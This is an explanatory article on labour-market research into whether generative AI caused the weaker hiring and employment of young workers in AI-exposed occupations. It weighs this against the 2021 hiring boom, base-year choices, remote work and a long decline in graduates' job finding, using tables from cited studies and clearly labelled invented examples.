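Employers made 75.6 million hires in 2021, 8% more than in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The monthly hiring rate rose from 4.0% in January to 4.5% in July and was at 4.5% again in November. Job openings grew much faster than hires, from about 1.3 per hire in January to 1.8 in December. Job finding stayed strong for longer than hiring did. Borovičková and Macaluso find that, for people with steady work histories, it peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

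A hiring boom distorts a comparison of jobs by AI exposure only if it was bigger in the more exposed jobs. Official figures sort hires by industry, not occupation, so they give only a rough idea of whether it was. The annual hiring rates below add up twelve months of hires, so they can exceed 100% in industries with high turnover.

| Industry | Change in number of hires, 2019 to 2021 | Hiring rate, 2019 | Hiring rate, 2020 | Hiring rate, 2021 |
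|---|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | +8% | 46.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| Information | +15% | 39.6% | 35.9% | 46.0% |
| Professional and business services | +7% | 64.8% | 66.1% | 69.5% |
| Finance and insurance | +5% | 26.2% | 25.7% | 27.0% |
| Retail trade | +15% | 57.7% | 66.0% | 67.5% |
| Accommodation and food services | +7% | 80.8% | 104.8% | 101.2% |

Among the three office-based industries, only information, which includes software publishers, had an exceptional year for hiring in 2021. Banks and insurers hired little more than before the pandemic, and shops increased their hiring as much as information companies did. The hiring boom was therefore not mainly in work exposed to AI.

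Software is the clearest exception. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) notes that advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply, as they would after a hiring bubble. The paper also offers the hypothesis that a tax change may have added to the fall. From the 2022 tax year, US firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of taking it at once.

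Most of the payroll gap remains when researchers leave out the technology sector, so over-hiring of developers doesn't seem to explain the whole decline among young workers. The boom could explain more of the decline only if it also raised hiring in other AI-exposed work, where official figures show less sign of a boom.

### How the end of a boom can look like an effect of AI

Suppose a software company expects several years of growth and hires in 2021 the juniors it would normally have hired in 2022 and 2023. It then needs few recruits in those two years, even without AI. A study that compares 2021 with 2023 would find a collapse in the company's junior hiring.

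The invented figures below show how much the base year can matter. In 2025 the monthly job-finding rate is 27% in both exposed and other occupations. The changes are in percentage points.

| Base year | Exposed, base year | Others, base year | Exposed, change to 2025 | Others, change to 2025 | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 30% | 28% | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| 2020 | 22% | 15% | +5 | +12 | −7 |
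| 2021 | 40% | 32% | −13 | −5 | −8 |
| 2022 | 37% | 31% | −10 | −4 | −6 |

With 2021 as the base, job finding in exposed occupations has fallen by 8 points more than elsewhere. With 2019 as the base, it has fallen by only 2 points more. The present is the same in both calculations. The 6-point difference arises because the boom raised job finding by 10 points in exposed occupations and by 4 points in the others:

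**Estimate from a boom year = estimate from a normal year − (boom in exposed jobs − boom in other jobs)**

Here that is −2 − (10 − 4) = −8. If the boom had raised both rates by 10 points, the two base years would have given the same answer.

A 2020 base is misleading for a different reason. The pandemic closed restaurants and shops, while many people in exposed occupations could keep working from home, so the comparison group had much further to recover. In the example, job finding in exposed occupations is higher in 2025 than in 2020. The estimate is −7 points only because job finding rose more in the comparison group, as waiters and shop assistants got their jobs back.

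The direction of the error also depends on the outcome being measured. Official hiring figures for 2020 include many workers whom employers had laid off that spring and then recalled, which helped push the hiring rate in accommodation and food services above 100%. Between 2019 and 2021, the hiring rate rose by 6.4 points in information and by 20.4 points in accommodation and food, a difference-in-differences of −14 points. Between 2020 and 2021, the same calculation gives almost +14 points. Changing the base year from 2019 to 2020 reverses the sign, even though both calculations end before ChatGPT was released.

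Using 2022 as the base is a problem because conditions changed during the year. Suppose that in the example the exposed rate falls from 40% in January 2022 to 34% in December, while the other rate falls from 32% to 30%. The estimate for 2025 is then −8 points measured from January, −4 measured from December and −6 measured from the yearly average. The 2022 average therefore treats part of the boom as normal and also includes part of a decline that had already begun.

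Using 2019 as the base period avoids the pandemic, but it isn't automatically the right choice either. If the two groups were already slowly diverging, a comparison between 2019 and 2025 would include six years of that trend.

### Evidence that the decline began before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues use monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to find when job prospects began to worsen. For each of 22 broad occupation groups in each state, they estimate the chance that a worker is claiming unemployment benefits, which they call unemployment risk. Their AI exposure scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computer and mathematical work.

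Unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI is usually 20% to 80% lower than in unexposed ones. The gap widened in 2020 and 2021, then narrowed sharply from early 2022. Risk in the most exposed groups began to rise months before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and levelled off in the quarters after it. If AI had driven the increase, we would expect little change at first, then a steady rise as firms adopted the technology.

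GitHub's Copilot, an earlier AI product that completes computer code, probably didn't start the rise. It became publicly available in June 2022, but unemployment risk rose just as early among office staff, engineers and legal workers, who had no use for it. In a few states, including California and Washington, risk in computer occupations increased after ChatGPT's release, unlike in the country as a whole, and Frank and colleagues accept that AI may have contributed there.

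These results also have a base-period problem. Benefit claims were at their lowest in early 2022 because the job market was so strong, so some rise was to be expected as the market returned to normal. Frank and colleagues report that overall risk after ChatGPT's release was close to its pre-pandemic level. But the advantage of exposed occupations over other occupations, which is usually between 20% and 80%, vanished completely in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Something besides the end of the boom therefore seems to have hurt exposed workers, though it began too early for ChatGPT to have started it.

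Benefit claims are also a poor measure of how hard it is for beginners to find work. Graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim, so employers could stop hiring new graduates entirely without raising unemployment risk on this measure. The flat line after 2022 is therefore weaker evidence against an effect of AI on young workers than against an effect on experienced workers.

To study graduates directly, Frank and colleagues use 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. For each graduating class and month, they compare the class's share of the most exposed first jobs with its share of all first jobs:

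**Job gap = (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs**

If the class of 2022 took 10% of all first jobs starting in a month but only 8% of the most exposed ones, its job gap would be −20%.

The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. They took more than their share of the jobs most exposed to AI in their first four months on the job market, and this advantage faded after about half a year. The classes of 2021, 2022 and 2023 did worse in their first few months and again about a year after graduating. The shortfall for 2021 and 2022 graduates began months before ChatGPT's release and changed little afterwards. Frank and colleagues found no such shortfall in the least exposed jobs.

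Oddly, the class of 2021 struggled to enter exposed jobs during a hiring boom. This may be because the measure compares graduating classes with one another. The pandemic had delayed job searches for the class of 2020. If members of that class took exposed jobs in 2021, the next class's share would fall even if employers were hiring more people in total. The job gap therefore shows that recent classes did worse relative to earlier ones, but not that the number of exposed jobs for graduates shrank.

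Recent classes are under-represented in well-paid jobs as well as exposed ones, and the pattern is clearer by salary than by exposure. After ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 was significantly under-represented in the top seven of ten salary groups. This suggests that the shortfall in exposed jobs, which are often good jobs, is part of a general problem for graduates seeking good jobs.

Frank and colleagues show that differences in how long they could observe each class produced one result that appears to support the AI explanation. In every class before ChatGPT, graduates whose first job was highly exposed had found it faster than their classmates found other jobs. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, they seemed to take longer. But the data on job starts end in December 2024, so the latest classes had less time to find a job. When Frank and colleagues count only jobs that began within 12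 months of graduation, the class of 2023 again shows the usual advantage for exposed jobs.

### Shifts around the start of the pandemic

Government employment records show signs of an even earlier change. The simple estimates in *You're (not) Hired* show young people's hires in exposed industries dropping as soon as ChatGPT appeared. But Tucker's triple-difference estimates, which subtract the change for older workers in the same industries, give some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and separations had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

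The simpler method can miss such a shift during a boom. In an invented example, hires in exposed industries rise between 2019 and 2021 by 8% among young workers and 16% among older ones, while hires in other industries rise by 4% in both age groups. The simpler method shows young workers in exposed industries gaining 4 points on young workers elsewhere. But older workers in exposed industries gained 12 points on their peers elsewhere, so the triple difference is −8 points, which means the young were already losing ground to their older colleagues.

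Tucker suggests remote work and rising education levels among workers in exposed occupations as possible reasons. Neither explains why hiring of young people to fill vacated posts dropped abruptly in late 2022 relative to hiring of older workers. Such an abrupt drop is also hard to explain by AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026) that ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data protection for companies, did not launch until August 2023.

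### A decline that began around 2000

Cline and Kaymak use the Current Population Survey to track the job market for people aged 22 to 27 since 1976. They compare college graduates with people who finished high school but did not go to college. The exit rate below is the share of unemployed people who leave unemployment in a month, and the entry rate is the number of newly unemployed people divided by the number of employed people.

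| Group | Exit rate, 1976–2000 | Exit rate, year to June 2025 | Entry rate, 1976–2000 | Entry rate, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 47.0% | 37.1% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| High school only | 41.2% | 41.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Young graduates used to find work faster than young people without degrees, but by about 2019 their job-finding rate had fallen to the same level. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025), this slow decline is the main reason for young graduates' high unemployment today. People also leave unemployment by giving up the search, but the two groups have not diverged in how often they do so.

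Cline and Kaymak suggest that employers' demand for graduates grew faster than their demand for other workers only until around 2000, while colleges kept turning out larger classes. Few people noticed because the slow recovery after 2008 hit young people without degrees especially hard, which made graduates look fortunate. Cline and Kaymak conclude from the timing that neither AI nor the post-pandemic job market is the main cause.

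A trend like this can bias the estimate even when the base year is sensible. Graduates' exit rate has fallen by about 10 points from its average before 2001. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is 0.4 points a year, or 2.4 points between 2019 and 2025. If exposed occupations employed only graduates and other occupations employed none, the trend would account for the entire −2 point estimate in the invented example with a 2019 base. Real occupations are more mixed, so the bias would be smaller, but in the same direction.

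The long decline cannot explain everything that has happened since 2022, because a steady decline would not suddenly become steeper. Borovičková and Macaluso find that the exit rates of more and less exposed workers rose and fell together through earlier business cycles and separated only in 2023.

This is the best evidence in the survey data for a real change at about the right time. It partly conflicts with the insurance records, in which the relative position of exposed workers worsened from early 2022. The two may differ because many unemployed people never claim benefits, and because a patent-based measure of exposure ranks occupations differently from one based on what language models can do. In both, the decline extends well beyond people in their early twenties.

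### Falling through the old level

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed and unexposed occupations were on different paths before ChatGPT. To answer the objection about the boom, they use the panel of firms with records back to 2018. They track employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile relative to the least exposed. This relative employment rose by about 13 percentage points from its 2018–2019 level to a peak in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, which reversed the rise and left it about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

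By November 2022 the relative position of exposed young workers was roughly back where it had been before the pandemic, a point that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) stresses in its summary of the study. We can therefore repeat the exercise with different base years on real data:

| Base period | Relative change in exposed young employment to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | −17 points |
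| Mid-2020 | −30 points |
| November 2022 | −18 points |

In the payroll data, moving the base from November 2022 to before the pandemic changes the estimated decline in relative employment by about one point. The objection that a 2022 base exaggerates the decline therefore does not hold for this measure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that a correction should stop once it has undone the boom. The relative employment of young workers in AI-exposed jobs was back to its pre-boom level by late 2022, but it kept falling for more than three years after that, including a period when interest rates were steady or falling.

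The reply is weaker as an answer to the hiring boom in particular, because the peak in mid-2020 was something else. Relative employment in exposed occupations was high that summer because the pandemic had destroyed so many other jobs. In 2021, when information companies were hiring at an exceptional rate, the relative position of exposed young workers was already declining as restaurants and shops filled up again. The various measures reached their best point at quite different times:

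| Measure | Best point for workers |
|---|---|
| Relative employment of exposed young workers, payroll data | Mid-2020 |
| Monthly hiring rate during 2021, all workers | July and November 2021 |
| Unemployment risk in exposed occupations | Early 2022 |
| Job-openings rate, all workers | March 2022 |
| Job finding among people with steady work histories | November 2022 |

A month that is a neutral starting point for measuring employment can be close to a peak for job finding. The 13-point fall back to the old level therefore does not validate survey estimates that also start in late 2022. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about hiring itself, because hiring rates had largely returned to pre-pandemic levels by 2022 and the gap between exposed and unexposed young workers opened after that.

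Over-hiring could also push youth employment below its old level years later, because workers age. For example, a firm might normally employ 100 people aged 22 to 25 and 100 aged 26 to 29, then hire 20 extra beginners during the boom. Four years later, those 20 are in the older group. If the firm returns to its usual total of 200, it has room for only 80 people aged 22 to 25, 20% fewer than normal.

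Overhiring during the boom can explain a dip, but probably not one that keeps deepening until 2026. If 30% of the surplus workers leave each year, just over a quarter of a surplus from November 2022 would remain in June 2026. If half leave each year, less than a tenth would remain. As the surplus workers aged, they should also have raised employment among people in their late twenties in exposed occupations, relative to others of the same age. In the payroll data, that group's relative employment fell slightly.

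The pace of the decline is a bigger problem for the AI explanation, because on average it was about the same before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between mid-2020 and the release, the relative employment of exposed young workers fell by 12 or 13 points in about 29 months, or roughly 5 points a year. Over the next 43 months it fell by 18 points, also about 5 points a year. These averages rest on three points of a noisy series, and the two declines probably had different causes, since the early one reflects the reopening of restaurants and shops. That recovery had to end at some point, and something else then kept the decline going.

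Employment is 17 points below its old level, so the decline is not simply a return to normal, but the size of the gap doesn't show what caused it. AI is one possible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues name two others, disrupted schooling during the pandemic and the lasting move to remote work. The older decline in graduates' job finding may also have continued. Any of these could push employment below its old level and keep it there.

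### How to check for a boom effect

The simplest safeguard is to report the result for several base periods. This matters most for Anthropic's estimate of job starts, which uses only the 2022 average as its base. Suppose that job starts in exposed occupations in 2022 were 5% above their 2019 level, after allowing for the change in other occupations. A 14% fall from 2022 would then leave them 10% below their 2019 level. If they had been 10% above it in 2022, the same fall would leave them only 5% below, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in the survey.

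The series should begin before 2020, and preferably long before. Two years of payroll data are enough to estimate a normal level but not a trend. Records that cover earlier recessions would also show whether young people in exposed occupations usually fall behind when hiring is weak. The long series from Richmond makes this comparison by AI exposure, but for unemployed people of all ages. A version for people aged 22 to 25 would be more useful here, although the survey's small samples would make it noisy.

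Another check is to compare young workers with older workers in the same occupations. If a bank over-recruited at every level in 2021, its later cuts should affect experienced analysts as well as beginners. Experienced workers' employment responds slowly to a hiring freeze, so comparing new hires at different ages, as Tucker does, is more informative than comparing employment.

Finally, researchers can watch whether the decline stops at the pre-boom level, which payroll employment has already fallen below. Demand for office workers may now be recovering. The job-openings rate fell to 4.0% in December 2025, below its level at the start of the boom, but was back up to 4.6% by October 2026. Irwin reports that openings that month rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two of the most exposed sectors. If hiring of young people in exposed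 occupations recovers along with these openings, a long but temporary slump becomes the more likely explanation. If employers fill the new jobs with experienced people instead, the slump will have continued only for beginners.

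## Separating AI from remote work

Remote work arrived before the hiring boom and outlasted it, so it could have held back beginners in office jobs throughout these years. Occupations that are more exposed to AI also tend to offer more remote work. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) ranks 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often job advertisements offer remote work, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and accountants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

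### What beginners lose when colleagues are far away

An employer who hires a beginner accepts low output now in return for a skilled worker later. Remote work makes this a worse bargain if supervision takes more of senior colleagues' time, or if beginners learn more slowly. Lambert and Schindler build both effects into a model of hiring. In simplified form, a junior recruit is worth this much to the firm:

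**Value of a junior = (output − wage − cost of supervision + promotion rate × value of a senior) / (interest rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior produces $60,000 of work a year, earns $50,000 and takes up $10,000 of a senior colleague's time. The firm breaks even on her at first, but each year she has a 25% chance of promotion to a post in which she is worth $100,000 to the firm, and a 20% chance of leaving. With an interest rate of 5%, her value as a junior is 25,000 / 0.50, or $50,000, where 0.50 is the sum of the three rates. If remote work raises the cost of supervision to $15,000 and cuts the chance of promotion to 20%, her value falls to 15,000 / 0.45, or about $33,000. Firms in the model hire at each level in proportion to what a recruit is worth, so if juniors and seniors cost the same to recruit, the junior share of hires falls from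 a third to a quarter.

AI could also make beginners less valuable to employers, because their first drafts are worth less when a tool can write them. Remote work and AI could both reduce junior hiring, so separating their effects requires data.

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) provides the best evidence on training. It studies software engineers at a large online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked apart, so the teams that had sat together lost more contact. The paper compares how feedback changed in the two kinds of team, using 174,014 comments that 1,055 engineers received from colleagues on their code.

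Engineers who no longer worked near their teammates received 18.3% fewer comments on each program as a result. Those under 29 lost about 2.5 comments per program, while the loss for older engineers was too small to distinguish from zero. Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as being several states away.

Engineers also seem to have learned from the feedback. After the retailer began asking them to come in three days a week, those on teams based together became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a bug than those on scattered teams. The improvement was nearly twice as large among newer engineers. But mentoring takes up senior engineers' time. When the offices closed, senior engineers who had sat with their teams wrote 0.58 more programs a month relative to other senior engineers, a large gain given that the average engineer wrote about two.

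The retailer's hiring followed the same pattern. More than half of its new engineers were under 29 before the offices closed, less than a third were while they were closed, and the share rose back above half after they reopened. Even with the offices open, recruits for remote posts and satellite offices were seven to ten years older than recruits at headquarters. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may reflect who applied. Still, the retailer returned to hiring younger recruits in one of the occupations most exposed to AI, and partly after ChatGPT's release.

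This evidence comes from one company, and software engineers have an unusually formal system of feedback. Working remotely could harm a junior bank analyst more if she learns mostly by overhearing colleagues, or less if she learns from a structured training course that works just as well online.

### Graduate unemployment in jobs that can be done remotely

The same three economists looked for a similar pattern across the United States. The New York Fed published a summary in June 2026, *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026). It reports that average unemployment rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025 among college graduates under 29, and fell from 1.9% to 1.8% among older graduates.

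Using the Current Population Survey, Emanuel and colleagues divide graduates by whether their occupation can be done from home. From 2017–2019 to 2022–2024, unemployment in these "remotable" occupations rose by 0.88 percentage points among graduates under 29 and fell by 0.11 points among older ones, so the gap between the two age groups widened by about one point. In other occupations, the age gap jumped in 2020 and then returned to its old level. Subtracting the change in the age gap in non-remotable occupations, a triple-difference estimate, leaves an extra rise in unemployment of 0.65 points for young graduates in remotable ones.

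About 61% of young graduates are in jobs that can be done remotely, so this would add 0.4 points to the unemployment rate of all young graduates. Emanuel and colleagues calculate that remote work can therefore explain 64% of the actual 0.63-point rise.

The 64% estimate is very uncertain. The p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 1.23 points for the triple difference. At the lower end, remote work would explain about 7% of the rise in unemployment, and at the upper end more than all of it.

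Emanuel concludes that remote work, not generative AI, explains most of the increase, because the age gap opened during the pandemic and remains among occupations with the same AI exposure. The timing is good evidence that AI did not start the problem. The evidence is weaker for recent years, because the 64% calculation stops in 2024, before many firms used AI widely. AI could also have added to the effect of remote work, because finding a remote-work effect after adjusting for AI does not rule out a separate AI effect.

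One reader of the New York Fed article objected that experienced people want remote jobs and may have taken them from beginners. The reply was that people seldom change occupation, and that the share of the labour force in remotable occupations has hardly moved. This does not fully answer the objection, because competition could have increased within an occupation. A remote vacancy for a programmer is open to experienced programmers across the country, not just to those who live nearby. Remote work would then still have hurt beginners, but through competition rather than through its effect on training.

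### Hiring in four countries

Lambert and Schindler test remote work and AI against each other. They use 243 million records of new hires, which the data company Revelio Labs assembled mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million online job advertisements. The data cover the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The two outcomes are the share of new hires who go into junior positions and the share of advertisements that ask for no more than three years of experience.

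In all four countries, the junior share of hires was stable until 2019, dipped during the pandemic and then fell from late 2022. By 2025 it was 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Such similar declines in different economies suggest a common cause, but AI and remote work both spread through all four, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Lambert and Schindler measure AI exposure with β, the score for how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up. They measure remote-work exposure as the share of an occupation's job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered remote or hybrid work. They compare 2023–2025 with 2017–2019, so their base period predates the hiring boom. In one design, they follow each occupation in each state or region. In the other, they follow broad groups of jobs within firms and calculate exposure from the mix of occupations each firm recruited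 for before the pandemic.

The table shows the change in each outcome, in percentage points, for every standard deviation of extra exposure.

| Outcome and design | AI alone | Remote work alone | AI, with both included | Remote work, with both included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior share of hires, by occupation and region | −1.34 | −1.69 | −0.41 (not significant) | −1.42 |
| Junior share of hires, within firms | −1.59 | −1.88 | −0.45 (not significant) | −1.57 |
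| Advertisements for up to three years' experience, by occupation and region | −0.63 | −1.04 | +0.11 (not significant) | −1.12 |
| Advertisements for up to three years' experience, within firms | −1.03 | −1.29 | −0.15 (not significant) | −1.17 |

AI and remote work each appear to explain the decline when they are analyzed separately. When they are analyzed together, the estimated effect of AI on hires shrinks by about 70%, while that of remote work shrinks by only a sixth. The estimated effect of AI on job advertisements almost disappears.

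For scale, Lambert and Schindler compare financial analysts with construction carpenters, who are about two standard deviations apart in remote-work exposure. By 2025, roughly one in 20 analyst hires had shifted from junior to senior relative to carpenters.

Exposure measures what is common in an occupation, not what a particular employer did. So Lambert and Schindler also compare firms that advertised any remote work in 2021 or 2022 with firms that did not, matching them on both kinds of exposure. The junior share of hires fell by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at the firms that advertised remote work. A regional version is less informative because its measure is nearly the same as the occupation's general remote-work exposure. Its estimate shrinks from −1.98 to −0.13 once that exposure is included.

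The main result does not depend on any one occupation group. The UK is a partial exception among the four countries, because AI exposure there still predicts fewer junior hires by occupation and region after adjusting for remote work. Pay also fits the remote-work explanation. The gap between senior and junior starting wages grew more in occupations with more remote work, but not in those with more AI exposure. The model predicts a wider gap if juniors have become less valuable to employers.

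The timing is harder to explain, because remote work surged in 2020 but the junior share of hires did not start its long fall until late 2022. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring only once emergency arrangements had become permanent. The hiring boom may also have hidden the effect, since employers short of staff will take beginners even when training them is difficult. In one of the two designs, the decline in advertisements for less experienced people did begin around 2020, which fits remote work much better than AI.

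### What happens when two causes overlap

The following invented example shows how a calculation can account for both AI and remote work, and where it can go wrong. It divides 100 occupations into four kinds and gives the percentage change in young workers' employment in two scenarios.

| Kind of occupation | Number | Change if remote work matters more | Change if AI matters more |
|---|---|---|---|
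| Exposed to AI, remote (software developers) | 40 | −12 | −12 |
| Exposed to AI, on site (bank tellers) | 10 | −3 | −9 |
| Not exposed, remote (family therapists) | 10 | −9 | −3 |
| Not exposed, on site (electricians) | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Developers would have the same outcomes whether AI or remote work was the cause, and so would electricians. Eighty of the 100 occupations therefore provide no information about which cause matters more, however many millions of workers they employ. Only the other 20, the tellers and therapists, can be used to distinguish the two causes.

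In the first world, AI reduces employment by 3% and remote work reduces it by 9%. A researcher who ignores remote work finds that employment fell by an average of 10.2% in the 50 exposed occupations and 1.8% in the other 50. She would estimate that AI reduced employment by 8.4 percentage points, nearly three times the true effect. If she includes both causes, she in effect compares developers with therapists, who all work remotely, and tellers with electricians, who all work on site. Both comparisons give the correct reduction of 3 points.

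The first cost of this method is precision, because the answer depends on a few unusual occupations. If bank branches happened to be closing for some other reason, the tellers' figure would be wrong and so would the estimate for AI. Statisticians measure the general loss of precision with the variance inflation factor:

**Variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)**

Here R² is the share of the variation in one cause that the other cause predicts. In Lambert and Schindler's calculations with both causes, the factor is at most 2.4, so the margins of error are up to about 1.5 times (the square root of 2.4) as wide as they would be if the causes were unrelated. This moderate loss of precision cannot by itself explain why the AI estimate shrinks so much.

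But an effect of AI remains possible. In the occupation design, the 95% interval for AI's effect on the junior share of hires runs from about −1.1 to +0.3, and the lower end is not far from the original estimate of −1.34. In both designs, the remote-work estimate for hires is about one point larger than the AI estimate. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points, by a rough calculation, so the difference could be due to chance. It is clearer in the advertisements, where it is more than twice its standard error.

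The second problem is that estimates tend to attribute some of the effect of the worse-measured cause to the better-measured one. Suppose now that AI lowers young workers' employment by 12% in all 50 exposed occupations and remote work has no effect. The remote-work measure is perfect, but the AI score puts three in ten occupations of each kind into the wrong group.

| Group according to the scores | Number | Truly exposed | Average change |
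|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed, remote | 31 | 28 | −10.8 |
| Not exposed, remote | 19 | 12 | −7.6 |
| Exposed, on site | 19 | 7 | −4.4 |
| Not exposed, on site | 31 | 3 | −1.2 |

A calculation that includes both causes now gives −3.3 for AI and −6.4 for remote work. The estimate for remote work is larger because remote work helps identify the exposed occupations that the AI score missed.

Lambert and Schindler tested for this with simulated data in which AI caused the whole decline. When random noise in the AI score was as large as the true variation, their analysis wrongly attributed the decline to remote work in only 4.8% of simulations for hires and 2.2% for advertisements. They also tried other scores for AI and remote work, and the remote-work estimate was larger in 21 of 24 combinations.

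These checks make random error an unlikely explanation, but systematic error is harder to rule out. β is a judgement from 2023 about what AI could do, while the remote-work measure records what employers offered. If firms use AI mostly for work that people already do entirely on a computer, the share of job advertisements that offer remote work may be a better guide to actual AI use than β.

### The opposite result in payroll data

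Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted their payroll estimates for remote work and found that most of the gap remained. The figures below show how much less employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew between November 2022 and June 2026 in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
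| Share of advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 points | −17.1 points |

The first remote-work measure is the one Lambert and Schindler use. Controlling for it in the longer panel reduces the gap by 15% and raises the standard error from 3.6 to 4.6 points. The interval for the adjusted gap still excludes zero, running from about −6 to −24 points.

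The second measure, from the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman, only sorts occupations by whether people can do them from home. Emanuel and colleagues also use it, and note that it counts some jobs as remotable that are rarely done remotely, such as teaching. With a measure this crude, the bias could run in the opposite direction from the previous example, so that some of the effect of remote work is attributed to AI. The finer measure does reduce the gap more in the longer panel, but not in the shorter one.

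Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find that, among jobs people cannot do from home, young workers' employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. Remote work can hardly explain that directly, which makes this their strongest reply. They find the same pattern among jobs people can do from home.

In both cases, the evidence comes from the few jobs where AI exposure and remote work do not go together. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have to combine the two most exposed quintiles for on-site jobs, and the two least exposed for remotable jobs, to get large enough groups. Bank tellers and file clerks, who are exposed but work on site, may be losing work to online banking and digital records, with or without generative AI. Lawyers and family therapists, who can work remotely but are less exposed, usually need a graduate degree, so few of them are aged 22 to 25.

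Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's occupation design to the payroll data to test whether the difference in methods explained the disagreement. They estimated the change in the junior share of hires between 2019 and 2025, again in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure.

| Cause | Alone | With both included |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure | −1.06 | −1.52 |
| Remote-work exposure | −0.32 (not significant) | +0.59 (not significant at the 5% level) |

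Here, when AI and remote work are both included, the AI estimate grows and the remote-work estimate changes sign. The disagreement therefore cannot be mainly due to differences in method.

The size of the AI estimate depends on the base year. With both causes included, the estimate for 2018 is already 0.59 points below 2019, so the decline from 2018 to 2025 is only 0.93 points. The estimate had reached −0.64 in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. More than two-fifths of the decline between 2019 and 2025 therefore came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

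### Who counts as a junior

The two teams study different groups of junior workers. Lambert and Schindler use Revelio's seven seniority levels, which are based on job title and work history, and count the bottom two as junior. By this definition, about 67% of US hires in 2019 were junior. Brynjolfsson and colleagues define juniors as workers aged 22 to 25, who make up less than 10% of their sample.

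| | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Online profiles and job advertisements | Payroll records |
| Countries | United States, United Kingdom, Canada, Australia | United States |
| Definition of junior | Two lowest of seven seniority levels, or up to three years' required experience | Age |
| Main outcome | Junior share of hires or advertisements | Number of young people employed |
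| Likely gaps | People without an online profile | Small and short-lived firms |

A 45-year-old who starts again in a new trade may be junior by title but not by age, while a 25-year-old programmer with a senior title is junior only by age. The junior share measured by title would also fall if firms began to advertise the same entry-level posts as "associate" jobs, even if they hired the same graduates. A measure based on age, however, cannot distinguish a beginner from someone of the same age who has worked since leaving school.

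The definitions could produce opposite results if the two causes affect different people. Remote work might lead firms to prefer anyone with a few years' experience, whatever their age, while AI might mainly replace the work of new graduates. Nobody has shown that this happened. Researchers could test it by applying both definitions to the same hires, for example by estimating age from the graduation dates on online profiles.

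The junior share of hires also stays the same if junior and senior hiring fall by the same proportion. Suppose a bank normally hires 60 juniors and 40 seniors a year, and AI leads it to cut both by a quarter. It then hires 15 fewer juniors, but their share of hires is still 60% (45 of 75). Lambert and Schindler therefore limit their conclusion to the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025 and do not rule out a strong effect of AI on the labour market. In their data, the junior share fell both because junior hiring dropped and because senior hiring grew, to between 5% and 21% above its earlier average.

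### Remote firms may adopt AI sooner

Both teams treat AI and remote work as competing explanations. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Gregor Schubert and David Deming suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. This is plausible because remote staff already exchange work as files and messages, which AI tools can handle.

If remote work led firms to adopt AI, and AI then reduced junior hiring, researchers comparing remote firms with other firms would attribute the whole decline to remote work. Lambert and Schindler's comparison of actual employers has this weakness because they matched firms on how exposed their occupations were to AI, but had no equally broad record of which firms used it. Their estimate of 1.0 to 1.3 points could therefore include some effect of AI.

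The two causes might also reinforce each other. A senior engineer working at home may find it quicker to give a small task to an AI tool than to explain it to a new recruit on a video call. In the office, she might have given it to the recruit. If employment fell only where both causes were present, the first example would show −12 for developers and zero for everyone else. A calculation that adds the two effects would attribute half of the fall to each, although neither would have reduced employment alone.

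Lambert and Schindler checked for such a combined effect by adding a term for occupations that score high on both measures. If the causes reinforced each other, the term should be negative. It was close to zero in three of their four versions and positive in the fourth, so occupations with both kinds of exposure did not lose more junior hiring than expected from the two effects separately. This is evidence against the causes reinforcing each other across occupations, but two firms that employ the same kinds of people can still differ in how much they use AI.

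## Separating AI from interest rates, education and weak hiring overall

Remote work spread unevenly, so researchers can compare occupations with a lot of it to those with little. But interest rates rose for every employer at once. To find out whether the increase hurt young people in occupations exposed to AI, researchers have to rely on timing or on estimates of which jobs are hurt most by higher borrowing costs.

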